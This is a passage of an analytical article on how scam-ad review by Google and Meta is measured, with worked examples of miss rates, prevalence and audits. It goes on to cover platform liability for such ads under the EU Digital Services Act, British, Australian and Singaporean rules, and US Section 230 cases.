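Taiwan's government and Meta reported very different declines in scam ads after the same law, partly because they counted different things. Google and Meta publish how many ads they remove worldwide but not how many bad ads their review lets through, and nobody can judge ad review without both figures.

### Four measures

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator |
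|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | Violating ads that review fails to stop | All violating ads that advertisers submit |
| Prevalence | Views of violating ads | All ad views |
| Wrongful-action rate | Removals or bans made by mistake | All removals or bans |
| Average time to removal | Total hours that violating ads ran before removal | Violating ads that ran and were later removed |

The miss rate needs a rule for ads that the platform removes late. If Meta takes down the Duarte video after a week, the video counts as missed under a strict rule and as stopped under a lenient one. The example below uses the lenient rule. The average time to removal leaves out ads that the platform never removes, so a platform that gives up on its hardest cases will look faster.

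Suppose a small platform shows a million ads in each of two years. Ads it never removes get 100 views each, and ads it removes late get 25. In the first year, one viewer in 200 reports a bad ad. In the second year, the fakes are better and users are tired of reporting, so only one in 1,000 does.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Violating ads submitted | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Removed before anyone saw them | 720 | 1,330 |
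| Removed later | 80 | 70 |
| Never removed | 200 | 600 |
| Views of violating ads | 22,000 | 61,750 |
| User reports | 110 | 62 |

The platform can truthfully announce that removals rose by 75%, that it now catches 95% of the ads it removes before anyone sees them, up from 90%, and that user reports fell by 44%. Meanwhile its miss rate rose from 20% to 30%, and prevalence rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. Removals went up only because fraudsters submitted twice as many ads:

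removals = violating ads submitted × (1 − miss rate)

To work out the miss rate, the platform would need the number of violating ads submitted, which includes the ones it never noticed.

### Google's figures

Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads in 2025, including 602 million for violations that it associates most closely with scams. Its report says it stopped over 99% of the 8.3 billion before anyone saw them, which Google can calculate from its own logs. The report also says "We blocked over 99% of policy-violating ads before they ever served", and Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* repeats this in similar words. This second claim covers all violating ads, including those that Google never caught.

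On the first reading, Google caught up to 83 million ads only after they had started running. If all of them were scams, about 14% of the 602 million scam ads ran before Google removed them. The statistic doesn't measure how many ads Google never caught. The 99% would be the same whether Google missed another 83 million ads, a miss rate of about 1%, or another 8.3 billion, a miss rate of 50%.

Yearly removal totals don't show the failure rate either. According to PPC Land's *Google's 2025 Ads Safety Report*, Google removed 5.5 billion ads in 2023 and 5.1 billion in 2024. The 63% increase in 2025 could come from better detection, more bad ads or both. Google's country sheets are even less useful. They list 1.6 billion removals in the EU and 438.6 million in Australia, which is more than four times as many per resident in Australia. That difference probably reflects the mix of ads and local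 rules more than the quality of review.

Google lists sixteen categories of removed ads, and impersonation isn't one of them. Its rule on public figures falls under "misrepresentation", which had 421.5 million removals, but that category also covers many other kinds of deception. The sixteen categories add up to about 5.3 billion removals, leaving at least 3 billion with no published category.

The most specific figures on fake celebrity endorsements cover 2024. Rodriguez (2025), in *Our 2024 Ads Safety Report shows how we use AI to safeguard*, described how Google assembled a team of more than 100 experts to counter AI-made impersonations of public figures. Google permanently suspended more than 700,000 advertiser accounts, and reports of these scam ads fell by 90%. Google didn't give a total to compare the 700,000 with, and one fraudster may have held hundreds of the accounts. The fall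 in reports is better evidence. If viewers had seen as many fakes as before, they would have had to become ten times less likely to report them, which is hard to believe within a year. These ads very probably became rarer on Google. But Google didn't publish the number of reports, which could have fallen from 100,000 to 10,000 or from 500 to 50, and its 2025 report has no follow-up figure.

Google also says that it cut incorrect suspensions of advertisers by 80% in 2025, but it doesn't say how many it made in either year. If it made a million in 2024, an 80% cut would leave 200,000 in 2025, or 0.8% of the 24.9 million accounts it suspended that year. If it made 100,000, the rate would be 0.08%. Google presumably learns of most mistakes from successful appeals, so its count would leave out honest advertisers who gave up on appealing.

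Google acted on more than four times as many user reports in 2025 as in 2024, which suggests its earlier performance was weak. If users sent the same number of reports in both years, Google must have acted on fewer than a quarter of them in 2024.

### Meta's figures

In November 2025, Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far that year, according to Reuters articles reprinted by the Pulitzer Prizes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a full-year total of 159 million, 92% of which Meta removed before anyone reported them. A Meta spokesman cited the 159 million figure again in December 2026 when he rejected the European Commission's findings, according to Oman Observer's *Meta ordered to protect users From AI scams on Instagram, Facebook* (2026).

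"Before anyone reported them" is a weaker standard than Google's "before anyone saw them". If 50,000 men watch the Duarte video, none reports it and Meta removes it a month later, it counts towards the 92%. A company can also raise the percentage by ignoring user reports. Of every 100 scam ads Meta removed, 92 came down without a report and 8 after one. If Meta had acted on four times as many reports, it would have removed 124 ads, 32 of them after a report, and the percentage would have dropped to 74%.

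Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. If they produced 200 billion pieces, that could mean up to 200 million mistakes. Mistakes would be a much larger share of removals than of all content, because Meta leaves nearly everything up. The figure isn't specific to ads, so it has little bearing on how often Meta blocks a genuine endorsement.

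Meta can estimate the prevalence of a type of content from samples that its reviewers label. It publishes these estimates for violent and graphic content on Facebook (0.15% to 0.16%) and adult nudity on Instagram (0.09% to 0.11%). In March 2026 it published only a removal count for scam ads, though it promised more comprehensive data later.

By December 2024, Meta's staff had estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. Reuters did not report total ad views, so the share that went to scams can only be roughly estimated from revenue. Meta earned about $7 billion a year from these ads, or 4% of its $164.5 billion total. If a view of a scam ad earned Meta about as much as a view of any other ad, about 4% of ad views went to scams. If it earned half as much, the share was about 8%. With more than three billion daily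 users, 15 billion views a day come to four or five per user.

Stone said the documents Reuters saw gave a selective and distorted view of Meta's work on scams. The estimate of 15 billion scam views a day is also two years old. If views have since fallen by 58%, as Stone said user reports had over 18 months, there would still be about 6 billion a day. The 15 billion can't be compared directly with the 159 million, because the first counts views in a day and the second counts ads in a year.

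Face matching more than doubled Meta's detections of celeb-bait ads in tests, which gives one clue to its past miss rate. If the supply of such ads stayed the same, the older system must have missed more than half of them.

### Why user reports are a weak measure

Meta has described the fall in user reports in several ways: 58% over 18 months, 50% over a year and, in Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025), more than 50% over 15 months. The number of reports depends on three things:

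reports = views × chance that a viewer recognises the scam × chance that he then reports it

A regulator wants to know only the first of these. The second falls when fakes get better, and the third falls when a platform ignores reports, as Meta did with 96% of valid reports about scam messages in 2023.

Meta's ad targeting can also reduce reports of scam ads without reducing views. Users who click on a scam ad are likely to see more of them, because the system treats a click as interest, according to documents that Reuters reviewed. Suppose 1,000 views are split evenly between sceptics, who report 2% of the scams they see, and trusting users, who report 0.2%. The platform receives 11 reports. If targeting then gives trusting users 900 of the views, it receives about 4. Reports have fallen by roughly 65% while the number of views is unchanged, and most views now go to users who are more likely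 to lose money.

On 30 November 2026 the Commission said that Meta would give users a faster way to report illegal content. If it works, reports could rise even while scams fall, changing the relation between the two again.

In its newest figure, from the *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), Meta reports that its detection systems helped to cut user reports about the most frequently impersonated celebrities by over 80%. It also describes fraudsters moving on to doctors, military personnel, humanitarian workers and financial advisers, whose identities victims find harder to check. If reports about the celebrities fell from 800 to 160 while reports about everyone else rose from 200 to 600, for example, the total would fall by only 24%. The true fall could be smaller still, since relatives and fans often notice a fake film star sooner than a fake local doctor. The 80% figure is good evidence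 that Meta can protect people it has chosen to protect, such as Duarte, but weak evidence about how well it protects less famous people, such as local doctors.

### Searching the ad library

Anyone can search Meta's ad library, the public database of ads on its platforms, but it doesn't fully solve these problems. A keyword search may miss a video that uses Duarte's face and voice but never shows her name in writing. Outside the political category, American users can see only ads that are still running. Searchers also can't calculate a failure rate unless they know how many ads the search could have found.

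Meta also made searches of its ad library less reliable as evidence. In 2024, scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, including fake celebrity endorsements made with AI, upset Japanese regulators, and Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser. Meta's staff noticed that the regulators were using the library as a "simple test" of how well the company tackled scams. Staff then identified the keywords and celebrity names Japanese users searched to find fraudulent ads, ran those searches repeatedly, and deleted ads that looked fraudulent from both the library and the platforms. The stated aim was to make problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

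The method worked within a few months. Staff reported finding fewer than 100 such ads in one week, and none in the last four days of the effort. A prominent legislator, Fumiaki Kobayashi, told a local outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing, and Japan did not impose the verification rule. Meta added the method to a "general global playbook" that it has used in the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand.

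Stone replied that removing scam ads from the library is not misleading, since Meta also removes them from its systems. Fewer scam ads in the library, he argued, "means there are fewer scam ads on the platform". Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the practice "regulatory theater". Stone is right that the deleted ads were real scams and that deleting them protected people. But the regulators' searches were a fair sample only as long as Meta treated the ads they found like any others. If 10,000 scam ads are running and the searches regulators use most find 500, deleting those 500 cuts the search results by 100% but the number of scam ads by only 5%.

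### What outsiders have found

Researchers who search the library on a large scale don't have to rely on obvious keywords. For *Meta's Failing Ad Moderation* (2025), the European research group AI Forensics searched 450 million ads it had collected since August 2023 for identical or nearly identical text on many different advertisers' pages, then picked out the duplicates about health. It found more than 46,000 ads for unapproved drugs and deceptive cures, which Meta had displayed over 292 million times in Europe. Some used celebrity deepfakes, but AI Forensics did not publish a separate count in its summary. Dividing the 46,000 by the 450 million would not give a miss rate, because the method would overlook any scam that wasn't duplicated or wasn't about health.

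These ads averaged about 6,300 views each, which can be combined with Meta's own numbers to make a rough estimate of the miss rate. Fifteen billion views a day is about 5.5 trillion a year. At 6,300 views per ad, that would take about 870 million scam ads, and Meta's 159 million removals would imply a miss rate of about 85%. At 100,000 views per ad, it would take 55 million ads, and the miss rate would be about 26%. Both calculations mix different years and ignore the views that ads received before they were removed. They mainly show that the removal and view totals are consistent with a wide range of miss rates.

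The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* examined the biggest spenders on US political ads over four periods ending on 1 July 2025, covering the first 15 pages of results for each period. It counted an advertiser as a scammer if it met at least two of five criteria, such as offering a government benefit that fact-checkers had exposed as fake. It found 63 scammers, who had run more than 150,600 ads and spent $49 million. Many of the ads used deepfakes of Donald Trump, Elon Musk, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez or Bernie Sanders to promote fictitious cheques and spending cards.

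Meta keeps political ads in the library for seven years, so this audit also covers what happened to them. Meta had removed ads from all 63 advertisers within the previous year, yet 30 were still advertising on 30 September. Six accounts each spent over $1 million before Meta disabled them or they disappeared. One advertiser, Senior Health Daily USA, ran 59 identical versions of an ad about a Medicare spending card. Meta removed more than three-quarters of them, so up to 14 copies may have stayed up even though Meta had already judged that the ad broke its rules. The sample of top spenders leaves out small advertisers and those Meta stopped early, so it can't give a general failure rate.

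Between December 2025 and March 2026, 13 consumer groups working with BEUC sent platforms 893 notices about ads for suspected financial scams to test how the platforms respond to complaints.

| Platform | Notices | Removed after the notice | Rejected | Ignored | Reported as already removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 503 | 146 (29%) | 216 (43%) | 90 (18%) | 51 (10%) |
| TikTok | 360 | 79 (22%) | 74 (21%) | 73 (20%) | 134 (37%) |
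| Google | 30 | 18 (60%) | 7 (23%) | 5 (17%) | 0 |

Excluding the ads reported as already removed, TikTok took down 35% and Meta 32%, so the gap between them nearly disappears. Google's sample is too small for a firm comparison. Every ad in the test had already passed review, so the results measure how platforms respond to notices, not how many scams they block.

They also depend on the groups' judgement. BEUC's *Consumer groups file complaints against Meta, TikTok and Google* describes the ads as "suspected of breaching EU law", and some may have been bad offers rather than frauds. The examples in BEUC's *Sponsored by Scammers Annex* (2026) are mostly quick loans and trading tips, so the test does not isolate celebrity impersonation. Some rejections had little to do with the ad. Meta told a Slovenian group that the group had sent a link to the whole ad library. The group replied that it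 had not, and Meta then took the ad down. TikTok told a French group that an ad was already gone when it still appeared to be online.

An earlier Polish test had a worse result. CERT Polska, the country's computer security response team, reported 122 fraudulent ads to Meta in 2024. Meta removed 10, left 106 up and did not answer in 6 cases. Poland relied on the test in August 2026 when it asked the Commission to fine Meta €250 million, according to *Poland Wants Brussels to Fine Meta €250m* (2026), a blog post by DuckDuckGoose, a company that sells deepfake detection. The rise from 8% removed in Poland to 29% in BEUC's test does not establish that Meta improved, because the two groups chose different ads.

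Platforms respond far better to some official bodies. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which regulates advertising in Britain, received 2,589 reports of possible scam ads in 2025 and sent platforms 169 alerts, according to its report *A year in scams*. Platforms met the ASA's 48-hour deadline for confirming removal 96% of the time, up from 70% in 2024. The deadline runs from the ASA's alert, so removing an ad that has already run for a month can still count as a success. Ten of the alerts concerned deepfake videos, all promoting cryptocurrency scams. This is the only separate count of deepfakes in any of these tests, and it reflects what the British public happened to report.

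Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms must give priority to notices from approved organisations called trusted flaggers. One of these, the Lithuanian centre Debunk.org, had 26,255 Facebook pages taken down in 2025 for fraud, illegal gambling and impersonating public authorities. According to SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026), Debunk.org linked these pages to about 5.9 million ads. If Meta counted all of these ads among the 8% of scam ads that it removed after a report, one small organisation accounted for nearly half of that 8%. Debunk.org estimated the ads' combined reach at 2.34 billion, but this is not a number of people, because the same account can be counted for many ads.

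Investigate Europe reports that a four-person trusted flagger team at the Vienna Institute for Applied Telecommunications searches the ad library for investment scams and other illegal ads and asks platforms to remove them. This can get scams taken down, but a list of the ads a team found doesn't show what share of such ads the platform missed.

Evidence on Google is thinner, but the German consumer association vzbv found that half of 650 fake-shop websites had advertised on Google or Meta. According to BEUC, the five largest had received at least 134 million ad impressions on Google's platforms. Those impressions are compatible with Google's 99% figure because it is not a share of all bad ads.

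Most of the evidence on removal times comes from individual cases. EDMO (2025), a European network that studies disinformation, describes a Facebook page that used deepfake videos to sell unapproved diabetes products. The page had accumulated 500 ads when it was deactivated, 40 days after its creation.

The official records that the DSA requires, like the companies' own, omit ads that review missed. Platforms must publish transparency reports that count notices and decisions and indicate how accurate their automated moderation is. They must also send the reasons for each removal or restriction to a public database that the Commission runs. Both records start from a platform's decision, so the Duarte ad would appear in neither if review missed it. The database's label for impersonation also covers hijacked accounts, so it does not isolate celebrity cases. The European Commission's *Commission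 preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports a preliminary finding that neither company gave researchers adequate access to public data, which makes it harder for outsiders to measure what review misses.

Officials sometimes count victims or losses instead, which avoids relying on the platforms' detection. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment-scam losses in 2023, and Singapore's police said in February 2024 that more than 90% of social media fraud victims there had been scammed through Facebook or Instagram, according to Reuters. But a platform with more users will have more victims even if its review is as good as other platforms', and these figures include scams in messages and free listings as well as ads.

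### What a sound estimate would require

A sound estimate of the failure rate has to start with a random sample of approved ads, because the missed fakes are among them. Suppose a platform approves 100 million ads in a month, and auditors find 40 fake celebrity endorsements in a random sample of 20,000. That is 0.2%, which implies about 200,000 among all the approved ads. The platform also reports removing 300,000 such ads. The auditors check 1,000 of those and find that 100 were genuine endorsements, so the platform correctly removed about 270,000.

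miss rate = 200,000 ÷ (200,000 + 270,000) = 43%

The same audit gives a wrongful-action rate of 10%. With 40 fakes in the sample, chance alone means the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 49%. A sample four times as large would halve that range. To estimate prevalence as well, the auditors would sample views instead of ads, so that ads with more views count for more.

To judge each ad correctly, the auditors also need the ad and landing page that users saw, or they will miss what cloaking hides, as the platform did. For any ad that shows a public figure, someone has to ask that person or their agent about permission. If 200 of the 20,000 sampled ads showed a public figure and each inquiry took an hour, the inquiries would take one person about five weeks, which is trivial for a company of Meta's size.

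A miss rate shouldn't rely on the platform's definition of a violation. Under Meta's rules, 77% of the scams on the Singapore police list were not violations, so they would not be counted.

Auditors can't rely on totals the platform prepares. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examines a comparable arrangement, in which an outside reviewer checks whether Meta meets the terms of a US settlement over housing ads. Meta pays the reviewer and chooses it with the Justice Department's consent. The reviewer recalculates the results from Meta's summary data but can't see internal data and runs no test ads, so it can do little to check whether the summary data are accurate. The researchers recommend adding test ads. For celebrity endorsements, auditors could submit fakes of a celebrity who agreed to it. They would know how many they had submitted,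 so they could count how many review missed. They would have to stop each ad as soon as it was approved, and their fakes might be easier or harder to catch than scammers' fakes.

Researchers can estimate prevalence without a platform's help by recording what volunteers see. For *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023), Ali, Goetzen and colleagues collected 165,556 ad views from 184 participants, who agreed to run a browser extension for three months in 2021 or 2022. They classified more than 32,000 of the ads and analysed the 132 participants who had each contributed at least 30. For the median participant, 10% were problematic, a category that included scams but also clickbait and ads for sensitive products such as alcohol. Some participants saw more than three times that share, and older participants saw more deceptive ads.

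The study is too old to describe today's Facebook and covered only desktop computers, but its method would suit a study of fake endorsements. If one view in 1,000 showed a fake endorsement, a panel of this size would record about 166. A new panel would need to cover phones and several countries, and include plenty of men over fifty, who would see the Duarte ad. It would also need to run for several years with the same definitions, so that researchers could tell whether scams had fallen or scammers had moved to less famous faces or less protected countries. The organisers would have to keep participants' identities secret from the platform, which could otherwise remove the scam ads from those people's feeds.

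## When platforms are liable for the scam ads they run

A law can require a platform to run an adequate system for stopping scam ads, or it can make the platform pay for the harm a particular ad does. A platform with excellent review that misses the Duarte video once has probably met the first kind of duty, but a man who lost his savings to the video could still have a claim if the law covers single ads. A platform with careless review may be breaking its duty to run an adequate system even if it happens to reject the video. The EU relies mainly on duties about systems. Most of the American lawsuits try to hold platforms liable for particular ads, and the platforms' usual defence is Section 230, a 1996 statute that generally protects online services from liability for content supplied by others.

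### The EU's duty to manage risk

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) puts its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or a tenth of its population, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). Article 34 of the Act requires these services to assess the "systemic risks" that arise from their design and use. They must do so at least once a year and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. A tool that writes ad copy for millions of advertisers might be such a feature.

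Article 35 then requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. These can include changes to their advertising systems and content moderation. Platforms must also consider the effect on fundamental rights such as freedom of expression, so blocking every ad that shows a famous face would be hard to defend.

The DSA sets no maximum miss rate, so an audit finding that a platform missed 43% of fake endorsements would not by itself prove a breach. The case against the platform would be much stronger if it could have cut the rate to 20% at modest cost and had not tried.

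*The EU's high stakes bet on taming deepfakes*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, describes Article 35 as requiring the largest platforms to mark deepfakes. That is too strong, because Article 35 introduces its list of measures with the words "may include, where applicable", and a platform could argue that other measures are enough. Marking is also a poor remedy for fraud, and a platform that knows the Duarte video is fake should remove it.

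### The Commission's findings against Meta

The European Commission opened its investigation of Meta in April 2024 and published preliminary findings about scam ads on 3 December 2026. It drew partly on complaints that the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators had passed on.

The European Commission found that Meta had not properly assessed how severe or probable the risk from scam ads was, and had given too little attention to tactics that scammers use repeatedly. Its example, which closely resembles the Duarte ad, was AI-generated or manipulated content that impersonates public figures and falsely suggests they have profited from an investment.

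The Commission also found Meta's countermeasures inadequate. Meta identified the risk in its first four annual risk reports, but the risk stayed largely unchanged, and Meta failed to introduce measures to detect fake accounts created to post scam ads in bulk. This criticism may be harder to answer because Meta can't say it was unaware of the risk. The Commission had also preliminarily found in October 2025 that Meta did not give users a simple way to report illegal content.

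The Commission suggests that Meta verify advertisers, improve its reporting tools, train human reviewers to recognise scam ads and give them the resources to act. The Ronaldo Nazário case shows that resources alone would not be enough, because Meta did not allow its ordinary reviewers to enforce the ban on impersonating famous people.

Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). It cited the number of ads it had removed, the 16 million accounts it had taken down for links to criminal scams, and its AI tools for detecting celeb-bait. The removal totals don't address the Commission's complaint, which concerns the millions of ads that ran. The detection tools are a better defence. Meta brought face matching to the EU in March 2025, and it can argue that the law requires proportionate effort, not an end to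 scams.

Meta can now inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, while the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can issue a non-compliance decision and a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Based on Meta's 2025 revenue of about $201 billion, the maximum would be about $12 billion, compared with the $1 billion in penalties that Meta once expected for scam ads. The fine must reflect the nature, gravity, recurrence and duration of the breach, so it could be much lower.

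The delay weakens the threat of a fine. Suppose the EU accounts for a quarter of the $7 billion a year that Meta earned from "higher risk" scam ads. In the two years and seven months between the opening of the case and the preliminary findings, those ads would have brought in about $4.5 billion. If Meta thought it had an even chance of escaping a fine, the fine would have to exceed $9 billion to make tolerating the ads unprofitable. The DSA allows a fine of that size, but it would be three-quarters of the maximum.

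Fining a platform does not compensate the victims of its scam ads. The EU's Digital Services Act lets users seek compensation for losses caused by a breach, but it is difficult to prove that a failure in a platform's whole review system caused a particular loss. Suppose better review would have stopped 40% of the scam ads that got through. Each victim could then show only a 40% chance that it would have stopped the ad that defrauded them. If a court required them to show that this was more likely than not, every claim would fail, even though 40% of the losses were avoidable.

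In *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns*, BEUC welcomed the Commission's findings and asked it to investigate TikTok and Google too. BEUC's own test supports the request at least for TikTok, which removed a share similar to Meta's of the ads still running when consumer groups reported them.

### Britain, Australia and Singapore

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 is more specific than the DSA about advertising. It requires the largest social media services to run proportionate systems that prevent users from encountering fraudulent ads, limit how long they stay up, and remove them quickly once the company knows about them. But these duties apply only to services on a register kept by the regulator, Ofcom, which had not published it by the end of 2025.

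Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, covers industries that scammers use, including banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms. Companies must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams. These duties apply to an industry only after the government designates it, and at the end of 2025 the government was still consulting on the designations. Platforms therefore did not yet face the A$50 million fine that Reuters mentioned.

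Singapore's Online Criminal Harms Act lets police order a platform to take particular measures. In September 2025 they ordered Meta to act against scams that impersonated senior government figures. In December, according to Reuters articles reprinted by the Pulitzer Prizes, the home affairs ministry said it would broaden its existing measures, some of which require facial recognition to prevent the impersonation of public figures. The ministry had also asked Meta for a formal explanation and said it would take enforcement action if Meta had broken the law.

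| | Main duty | Maximum fine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Assess and reduce systemic risks | 6% of worldwide turnover | Preliminary findings against Meta in December 2026 |
| Britain | Run systems that prevent and remove fraudulent ads | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | Not yet enforceable at the end of 2025 |
| Australia | Take reasonable steps against scams | A$50 million or more | Platforms not yet designated at the end of 2025 |
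| Singapore | Carry out the measures that police order | S$1 million, plus daily fines | Order to Meta in September 2025, with wider measures announced that December |

An order like Singapore's is easier to enforce than a duty to take proportionate measures, because the police only have to check whether Meta followed it. But the S$1 million fine is small for Meta, which earns that much in about two minutes. An order to protect named officials also leaves out the regional doctor, while the EU's duty covers her in principle.

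None of these laws makes a platform refund every victim, but the EU may adopt a partial version of that duty in its payment rules. In November 2025, negotiators provisionally agreed that a platform that leaves fraudulent content up after someone reports it would have to repay banks that had compensated the victims. Platforms could then be liable for individual ads, but only after a report, and many scam ads have already defrauded their victims by then.

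### Section 230 and who made the ad

In the United States, Section 230 stops courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Whether a platform can be liable for a scam ad therefore usually depends on whether it helped to create the ad. The statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it, so the scammer and the platform can both be providers of the same ad.

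The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, says that a website helps develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially" to what makes the content illegal. The Duarte ad is illegal because it falsely presents her as recommending the app. Meta would contribute to that falsehood if its software added a sentence in which Duarte promises safe profits, but not if it only showed the ad to 50,000 men, even though that would make the harm much worse.

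Section 230 is a defence, so Meta has to show it applies. Courts usually consider it when Meta asks them to dismiss a case, before any evidence has come out, and at that stage they assume the plaintiffs' factual claims are true. A plaintiff who describes a real dispute about Meta's role can therefore continue with the case, but this does not prove Meta did anything wrong.

| Case | Who sued | Meta's alleged role | Result |
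|---|---|---|---|
| *Calise* | Users who responded to scam ads | Soliciting and assisting the advertisers | In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred the claims that did not rest on a contract |
| *Forrest* | An impersonated businessman | Tools that shaped how the ads looked | In June 2024 a judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230 |
| *Bouck* | Investors in a Chinese penny stock | Generative AI that wrote parts of the ads | Got past Section 230 in March 2026, but dismissed in June on other grounds |
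| *Suddeth* | Impersonated financial advisers | Targeting and amplifying the ads | Dismissed in March 2026, with permission to try again |

In *Calise v. Meta*, the appeals judges held that a platform does not lose its immunity for helping advertisers "just because it could be misused by third parties", as Stieber (2024) reported. Users could still sue over broken promises, because a company's duty to keep them doesn't depend on who wrote the ad. Judge Ryan Nelson, who wrote the opinion, also wrote a separate one urging courts to reconsider how much immunity they give large technology companies.

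Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, sued Meta because scammers had used his likeness to promote fake cryptocurrency investments. His case is the closest of the four to Duarte's. He argued that Meta's tools determined what the finished ads looked like, and the judge decided that this raised a question of fact.

On 24 March 2026 a California judge, Richard Seeborg, decided both *Bouck* and *Suddeth* and reached opposite results. In *Suddeth*, scammers had used the name, photograph and invented quotations of John Suddeth, a Florida adviser, to promote shares in Pheton Holdings. People who clicked on the ads joined a WhatsApp group where someone posing as Suddeth told them to buy. The stock then lost about 90% of its value within minutes.

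The advisers argued that Meta had developed the ads by amplifying them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called this "nothing more than an averment of facilitation" in its *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026). The court reasoned that the scammers alone had chosen to use the advisers' faces and invent their endorsements, and that the targeting tools were neutral because an honest advertiser would use them in the same way.

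*Bouck* also concerned a penny stock, China Liberal Education Holdings. One ad appeared to show Kevin O'Leary, an investor from the television programme *Shark Tank*. Another used Savita Subramanian, Bank of America's head of US equity strategy, and promised daily returns of 30% to 40%. According to the complaint, the scammers used Meta's tools to run at least 86 versions of the Subramanian ads. Because those tools included generative AI, the judge held that Meta might have created some of the false statements itself.

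The two rulings are consistent, but they make liability depend on whether the platform helped write the ad, which matters little to victims. A platform may lose its protection if it rewrites a scammer's headline, but it keeps that protection if it shows his own video to the people most likely to believe him, even though this may do far more damage. This follows from the statute, under which protection depends on who provided the information, not on how effectively it was spread.

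### The securities law trap

The investors in *Bouck* got past Section 230 by arguing that Meta had helped write the ads, but they lost in June because of that argument. The Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 bars large class actions under state law over false statements connected with buying or selling nationally traded securities. Judge Seeborg reasoned that if Meta had helped write the ads, the investors were suing Meta over its own false statements, so the Act applied. If those statements had not influenced their decision to buy, the claims failed anyway.

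The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), calls this a familiar pattern in which plaintiffs get around Section 230 but then hit another obstacle. In July another ruling dismissed two similar suits over other penny stocks for the same reason. The investors could sue under federal securities law instead, but Goldman expects them to struggle to meet its requirements. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces that law, would not face the bar on private class actions. The SEC was investigating Meta over ads for financial scams, according to the internal documents that Reuters saw.

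Duarte would probably avoid this problem because she bought no shares and would be suing over the use of her face. Her supporter might avoid it too if the trading app was fake and never bought him any listed shares.

### Promises, warnings and pending suits

The advisers and the investors also sued for breach of contract. That claim failed because the judge found that Meta's terms forbid advertisers to run scams but don't promise that Meta will stop them. The terms say that Meta "aims" to protect users. Section 230 leaves room for contract claims, but a company can avoid them by promising nothing definite. A company that promised to remove every reported scam within a day would be easier to sue. In September 2026 Meta made a similar defence in another scam-ad case, calling it an "impossible task" to keep users from ever seeing misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court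 To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026).

Plaintiffs have also sued over what Meta failed to tell people. The advisers in *Suddeth* said that Meta had misled the public about safety, but the judge held that Section 230 barred this claim too. In the Ninth Circuit, a platform has a duty to warn only if it knows of a conspiracy that operates independently of the platform's role as a publisher, so knowing that criminals misuse its ad system is not enough.

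The advisers then dropped their claims about the ads and accepted that the impersonation had happened only in WhatsApp groups (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*). Meta called this concession "fatal" because, it says, Section 230 also covers private messages. At a hearing in August, the judge found Meta's arguments "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*. No final ruling appears to have been reported by early December.

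Plaintiffs in new suits are following *Bouck* in how they describe Meta's role. Three users from Florida, Georgia and Illinois filed a class action in San Francisco in early September, after ads led them to WhatsApp groups where scammers persuaded them to send money or cryptocurrency. They allege that Meta took part in "the creation, placement, and targeting of scam ads", according to MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026). The word "creation" matters most, since *Suddeth* suggests that a complaint about placement and targeting alone would fail. The plaintiffs may also avoid the securities-law problem, because they sent money to wallets rather than buying listed shares.

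In June 2026, a federal judge dismissed a separate private suit over fraudulent property ads, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026). In July, the Consumer Federation of America was still fighting Meta's claim to immunity, and Facebook users in another case were asking the Ninth Circuit to let their suit continue.

Governments have sued too. In December 2025 the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands accused Meta of "knowingly and intentionally" exposing users to fraud and profiting from it. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the company strongly disagreed. The suit relies on Reuters' reporting about Meta's internal decisions, as do parts of the later debate over penalty bids. A government does not need to find a victim who relied on a particular ad. But Section 230 also limits civil claims under state or territorial law, so a government still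 has to show that it is suing over Meta's own conduct. Charging suspected fraudsters more is a better example of such conduct than failing to remove their ads.

### Is a person's face intellectual property?

Section 230 does not limit "any law pertaining to intellectual property". The right of publicity lets people in many US states control the commercial use of their identity. If that right counts as intellectual property, Duarte could sue Meta over the video even if Meta only ran it.

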